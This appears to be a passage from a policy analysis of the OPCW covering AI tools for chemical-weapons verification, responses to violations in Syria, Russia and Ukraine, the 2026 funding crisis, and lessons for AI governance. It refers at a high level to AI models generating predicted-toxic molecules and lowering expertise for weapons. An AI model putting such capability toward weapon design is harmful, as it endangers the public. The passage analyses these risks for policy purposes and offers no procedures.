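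The system could work only with what states declare, so it would not have found Syria's unreported bombs and could not find a hidden workshop. A government could also falsify its figures carefully enough to keep them consistent with one another. Patterns in the figures cannot prove what a plant's owner intends. Declarations for plants in the fourth category may contain too little detail, a weakness Trapp noted in 2013.

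The clearest gain would be time, because staff who no longer had to type in figures could investigate the unusual ones. That might reduce the "failure by routine" that Zanders described, if someone followed up those figures.

The Secretariat may already use public information when choosing sites, and this information could extend the search beyond the declarations. The working group gives the modest example of using satellite images to check the terrain and access before a mission. Using AI to look for suspicious undeclared sites would address a larger gap, but governments would be more likely to object.

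### Identifying a chemical that is on no list

Laboratory instruments identify a chemical by its spectrum, a pattern of signals that works like a fingerprint. Software compares the spectrum with a library of known ones, so it cannot identify a chemical whose spectrum is missing from the library. AI models can predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure, which allows the library to include substances that nobody has yet made. Other models propose likely structures for a measured spectrum. Either approach could help inspectors work out what an unfamiliar agent is the first time it appears.

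Predicting a chemical's toxicity could also help the OPCW choose protective equipment before it has a sample. Luechtefeld and colleagues reported in 2018 that their model averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while the animal tests were 81 per cent reproducible. But such models learn from known chemicals, so they are likely to be least reliable for a new type of poison.

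Combining different sensors can reduce false alarms. If two detectors each raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless samples, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so for only 0.25 per cent. However, requiring both detectors to agree also means missing more real agents. If each detects 90 per cent of them, both will detect only 81 per cent. Statistical methods that weight each sensor by its known error rate can give a better balance between false alarms and missed agents.

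The OPCW group wanted laboratories to check all such models against reference standards, because findings about chemical weapons must withstand legal challenge. It also warned that an adversary could try to deceive AI detectors. It expected useful evidence from the OPCW's AI Research Challenge, which funds four teams, according to the AiXist Consortium.

The OPCW could most naturally do its own testing at the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, a laboratory and training site it opened near The Hague in 2023. Inspectors could also practise there with the virtual reality tools that the group recommended. In one system, from the University of Vienna and the non-profit Fondazione SAFE, simulated witnesses respond to a trainee's tone and may give wrong answers if the questioning is aggressive. The designers intended it for investigations of chemical incidents, but the same interviewing skills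 would be useful in the more searching inspections that Trapp proposed.

The Centre's usefulness depends on what inspectors are allowed to do at the sites they inspect. Better software in The Hague would make little difference to industry inspections if the limits on chemical analysis that Trapp described in 2013 still apply.

### How large the risk is

Those who see a large and growing risk stress that AI lowers the expertise needed to make a weapon. The working group wrote that design tools make it increasingly feasible for people with little chemistry training to identify toxic compounds. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that the leading AI companies set up, has a similar concern about general-purpose models. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues used a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Newer AI agents can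 also pursue a goal for long periods and try several approaches with little guidance.

The opposing argument is that someone with a design must still obtain the materials, make the substance without being poisoned by it, produce enough and deliver it to the victims. Aum Shinrikyo's history supports this argument. The cult did not need a new design, because chemists had known sarin for decades, but it made only a tiny fraction of what it had planned.

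These practical obstacles are formidable for anyone who wants tonnes of agent, but much less so for an assassin who needs only grams. A government with its own chemists and suppliers has already overcome most of them. AI would mainly save such a government time and help it find more poisons that are on no list. The additional poisons are a limited advantage, since unlisted ones existed long before AI. Scientists had known about the frog toxin in Navalny's case for decades.

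For small groups, the disagreement is largely about automated laboratories. Planning software cannot supply materials or practical skill, but a laboratory that takes orders over the internet might supply both. In a 2025 review of self-driving laboratories cited by the OPCW group, Tobias and Wahab judged the safety and security concerns manageable if people remain accountable and operators act early. They also found the technology's long-term course difficult to predict. The practical obstacles will remain high if these laboratories check their customers and screen their orders, but the case for concern becomes much stronger if many of them do not.

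The working group suggested that AI suppliers verify who their users are, block dangerous requests and test their models before release. The OPCW cannot impose these checks, because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group also wanted national authorities to have a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries. But in countries without comprehensive laws to carry out the Convention, those authorities may have little power to act on a warning.

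### What has followed the study

The OPCW announced the study on 11 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. Outreach has been the most visible follow-up. In June, the OPCW devoted its annual Seoul workshop on peaceful chemistry to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). eHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that China's vice minister of industry, Xie Yuansheng, offered at a September workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou, an international event, to help develop shared AI tools for the chemical weapons ban and to help developing countries catch up.

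Such meetings help carry out the recommendations on outreach and capacity building, which are also the easiest for governments to accept. The declarations system and the specialist staff will need steady funding. The European Union and the United States paid for the working group, but by October 2026 the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

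## Whether states respond when the ban is broken

States Parties have responded in some way to every major breach of the Convention, which is all that Zanders's test of failure strictly requires. Their responses changed the behaviour of countries that were late in destroying their weapons but wanted to finish. They did not change the behaviour of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, and they have had no visible effect on Russia, which denies breaking the ban.

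### The missed destruction deadlines

No country with a declared stockpile finished destroying it by the original deadline of April 2007. The Conference had expected this and agreed by consensus in December 2006 to extend the deadlines, giving Libya, Russia and the United States the longest extension the Convention allows, to 29 April 2012. Russia struggled partly because it lacked money. The Arms Control Association's *Funding CW Demilitarization in Russia* describes the task as beyond the means of a country rebuilding its economy and political system, and foreign governments helped to pay for it.

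By late 2011 all three countries were going to miss the second deadline too, and the treaty allowed no further extension. The Conference asked each to set the earliest date by which it could finish. Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had gassed in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. Kelle (2023), in *The CWC at 25*, considers this the only time members turned a norm of the regime into something different, because the late countries now set their own deadline.

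The vote did not settle whether the delay was lawful. In September 2012, Koplow wrote in *Train Wreck* that the United States and Russia were both violating the treaty. But Libya and Russia finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023. Tougher penalties would probably not have sped up the work, because the plants had to destroy nerve agent safely.

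### Syria under Assad

In August 2013 Assad's forces attacked Ghouta, outside Damascus, with sarin and killed more than 1,400 people. The United States and Russia brokered a plan under which Syria had to join the Convention, declare its weapons and give them up. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the international operation that followed disposed of 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. Governments gave more than €48 million towards it.

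Syria had not declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. The main responses below come from Kelle's article and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

| Date | Response | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Teams to check Syria's declaration and establish whether attacks took place | Director-General's own authority | Confirmed attacks; raised 26 issues about the declaration |
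| 2015 | Joint UN–OPCW investigation to name attackers | Security Council resolution | Implicated government forces and insurgents; ended in 2017 |
| June 2018 | Attribution by the OPCW itself | Conference vote, 82 to 24 | First report in April 2020 |
| July 2020 | 90 days for Syria to declare its remaining weapons and facilities | Council vote | Syria completed none of the measures |
| April 2021 | Suspension of Syria's voting rights | Conference vote, 87 to 15 | Syria still did not comply |

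A Director-General can send investigators without a vote, as Üzümcü did in 2014. No state had asked for a challenge inspection, so he relied on his general duty to uphold the Convention's purpose. His fact-finders could confirm that chlorine had been used, but they had no mandate to establish who had used it. The joint investigation had that mandate until Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed its renewal three times in the Security Council.

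Because no state has a veto at the OPCW, several governments tried to move the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons there. Britain helped lead this effort after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The Conference approved the change at a special session that June.

The Investigation and Identification Team investigates only attacks that the fact-finders have confirmed and that the joint investigation did not cover. It names those responsible if it finds "reasonable grounds to believe" they did it, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. It cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. In its first report, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin or chlorine three times at Ltamenah in March 2017. In its second, it concluded that a military helicopter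 had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Saraqib, where the gas affected 12 people whom the team could identify by name.

Some governments also acted outside the treaty. The United States bombed Syria after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and again after the chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. None of this made Assad comply. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* describes a decade of efforts by OPCW members "without success", efforts that ended only when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The 2013 plan at least kept the declared agents out of the rest of the war.

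### Whether attribution has become a norm

Kelle calls the 2018 decision a critical juncture, meaning a short period in which choices can put an institution on a new path. He thinks member states added a norm to the regime, the expectation that someone will identify the attacker. In his account, states first applied this norm beyond Syria when a growing number of them asked Russia to explain the poisoning of Navalny in 2020. He also draws on Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who argue that a norm's strength depends partly on how others react to a violation. This is close to Zanders's test. Kelle concludes from the majority's reaction that the ban on use is robust.

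Russia and its allies object that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame, that only an amendment could grant it, and that the matter belongs to the Security Council. The first point has some merit, because inspectors are mainly fact-finders under the treaty. But the treaty also requires those who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the weapon's origin. Leaving attribution to the Security Council would have let Russia block it, as Russia had just done.

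China objects to how the OPCW makes decisions. Wang Daxue, who led the Chinese delegation in November 2025, said that geopolitics was dividing the organisation and that members increasingly resorted to votes, according to China Daily (2025). Even the budget went to a vote in 2021 and passed by 102 to 12, according to Quinn's *OPCW*, a summary of that year's Conference. Voting let the majority act on Syria without winning over the minority. In late 2025 Nicole Shampaine, the US ambassador to the OPCW, said that Assad's loudest former defenders were pressing the organisation to abandon attribution (*Statement by H.E. Nicole Shampaine at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*).

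The new norm is also narrower than Kelle's term suggests. The team's mandate covers only attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the Director-General can help identify an attacker if a state asks for help while investigating a possible attack on its own territory. That could be useful to Ukraine, but it would not help victims whose government is the suspect.

Naming the attacker does not lead to punishment either. Russia and China have blocked the Security Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Kelle therefore thought the only available option was national courts that accept universal jurisdiction, the power to try grave crimes committed abroad. Governments can also drop their own penalties. In June 2025 the United States lifted sanctions on Assad's chemical weapons scientists as it normalised relations with Damascus, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's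 *Biological and Chemical Weapons*.

### The poisonings and the Schedules

The Salisbury attack led to the first change to the Schedules. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, and none of them was in the Schedules. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1, and Russia made a rival proposal.

The Convention has a simplified procedure for such changes. The Director-General evaluates a proposal and the Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a State Party objects. The Council backed the Western proposal, but Russia objected. It advised against the Russian proposal, and Burundi objected to that recommendation. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, which adopted them in November 2019 after Russia had revised its text.

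Russia and the countries accusing it could still agree on a list of chemicals, perhaps because this did not require them to agree on who was to blame. They reached the agreement 20 months after the attack. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, Navalny fell ill on a Russian domestic flight, and laboratories in several countries found a Novichok that was not on the new list.

Russia initially proposed that the OPCW send experts, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put four questions to Russia under the Convention's clarification procedure, the least confrontational way of raising a concern. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer the questions, and it accused Western governments of misusing the treaty. Fifty-five states repeated the request at that year's Conference, again without getting answers. The epibatidine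 accusation followed in 2026.

None of these governments requested a challenge inspection, which would have been the first under the treaty. One likely reason is that a few grams of nerve agent are easy to move before inspectors arrive. The accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence to choose the right site. If the team finds nothing, the accused government can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The first request will also look exceptionally hostile because the procedure has gone unused for so long.

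### Ukraine and the 2023 Review Conference

The allegations from Ukraine involve far more incidents. In a September 2026 letter to the US secretary of state about the OPCW, Gregory Koblentz, a chemical weapons specialist at George Mason University, and 18 other experts put the number of incidents reported since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 at almost 14,000 (reproduced in Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). The United States and several European governments accuse Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids, and chloropicrin, an irritant used in the First World War. Russia has made its own accusations against Ukraine.

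The letter describes the reported use as continuing on an unprecedented scale, but the number of reports from a war does not show how many attacks have been confirmed. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine at its request, and laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples from the front line in 2024. The experts did not say who had used it. Members also responded politically by not re-electing Russia to the Executive Council in November 2023, the first time it had failed to win re-election.

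The disputes over Syria and Ukraine also damaged the Fifth Review Conference in May 2023, which ended without an agreed final report, as the previous one had in 2018. The conference was the natural occasion for members to agree on the organisation's priorities once declared stockpiles were destroyed, and Kelle had wanted them to make attribution part of the OPCW's regular programme.

The annual meetings and the Secretariat then had to make changes piecemeal. Since June 2025, the Office of Special Missions has handled the gaps in Syria's declaration and continued the search for perpetrators, so part of what Kelle wanted has happened without the Review Conference. SIPRI reports that exchanges between members became less confrontational in 2025 as the situation in Syria improved, and that they again agreed on the budget by consensus.

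### Syria after Assad

The new Syrian government let the OPCW in. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the Secretariat's teams visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons scientists and collected thousands of pages of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the teams had information about more than 100 others. The work was slow and at times dangerous, and staff left the country in March 2026 because of the regional war. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the teams could account for them.

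In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that his country could ever produce a completely accurate declaration. Israeli air strikes on former weapons sites had made the search harder. As of May, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised since 2014 were still open.

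In July the OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the decision had 66 co-sponsors (2026, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*).

To do this, the members had to relax their own conditions. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure the Council had demanded, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to take "any progress made" into account, adding that the case would set no precedent. This was a sensible way to treat a government that had inherited the weapons and was helping to find them, but the OPCW gave up its main sanction before it knew the full extent of the programme.

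The Council also approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared weapons at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, as Newsday reported. By late September, Syria had destroyed just over half of the weapons found in May.

### The funding crisis

Much of the work in Syria depends on voluntary contributions. In November 2025 Shampaine said the trust fund was €6 million short for 2026 and urged other states to fill the gap. By May 2026 the OPCW estimated that it still needed €1 million for 2026 and another €12.5 million for 2027.

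The larger problem by then was the regular budget, to which every member must contribute. The United States, the largest contributor, had voted for the 2026 budget. It owed $17 million for that year, about a fifth of the total, according to the experts' letter. The U.S. delegation to the OPCW (2024) had said that the country had provided more than $140 million since 2022 to help states carry out the Convention. Erath attributes the change to general scepticism in Washington about international organisations, since both parties have traditionally supported the OPCW.

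In July 2026 the OPCW's financial advisers warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections within weeks. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat with long experience of disarmament, became Director-General that month. In mid-October she visited Damascus, which Koblentz took as a sign of Syria's progress. On 23 November, at the opening of the annual Conference, she told member states that a quarter of the €83 million budget was missing. According to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, she had told staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of Syria's munitions might also have to stop.

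A year earlier, members had agreed to a budget that would restore industry inspections to 241 a year in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, but that increase is now in doubt.

Unpaid dues threaten the response to violations that Zanders cares about, though they are not central to his account of failure. No state can veto an OPCW decision, but the largest contributor can stop much of the organisation's work by not paying. The Convention's penalty is weak, because a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

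### The OPCW as a precedent for AI institutions

Researchers who study how governments might control advanced AI have looked to the OPCW because chemistry, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers, governance and history of non-compliance of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It draws lessons for AI about verification, the balance of power between countries, adaptation to new technology, the tension between transparency and security, incentives to join, and enforcement.

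The OPCW's experience most clearly supports balancing power among members. Because no member had a veto, they could take over the work of identifying who had used chemical weapons after Russia blocked it in the Security Council. An AI institution that gave each leading power a veto would probably be unable to investigate any of them. The funding crisis also suggests that, whatever the voting rules, no single member should pay so much of the budget that it can halt inspections.

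The Convention combines a broad ban with a list that members can amend, an approach worth copying in an AI agreement. But the Novichok amendment took 20 months, which would be a very long time in AI. An AI agreement that regulated named models or fixed amounts of computing power would need a faster procedure, ideally one in which a single objection could not delay a change.

The OPCW reliably confirmed the destruction of weapons that states had declared, but it struggled with undeclared ones in Syria. Its experts recognised that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the hidden bombs until the government changed. This matters for proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training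 and rely on verification because its members did not trust one another. Large data centres are harder to hide than bombs, which should help, but research on smaller machines would be hard to find, much like Syria's undeclared sites.

Enforcement is the least encouraging part of the OPCW model. OPCW members identified a violator, condemned it and took away its vote, but the violator continued to break the ban. The OPCW also offers little guidance on protecting secrets during a hostile inspection, because no state has used the challenge inspection procedure.

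An AI agreement may not attract the OPCW's near-universal membership either. Erath notes a general view that chemical weapons have little military utility, so most governments gave up little by banning them. Many of those governments expect large military and economic advantages from AI.
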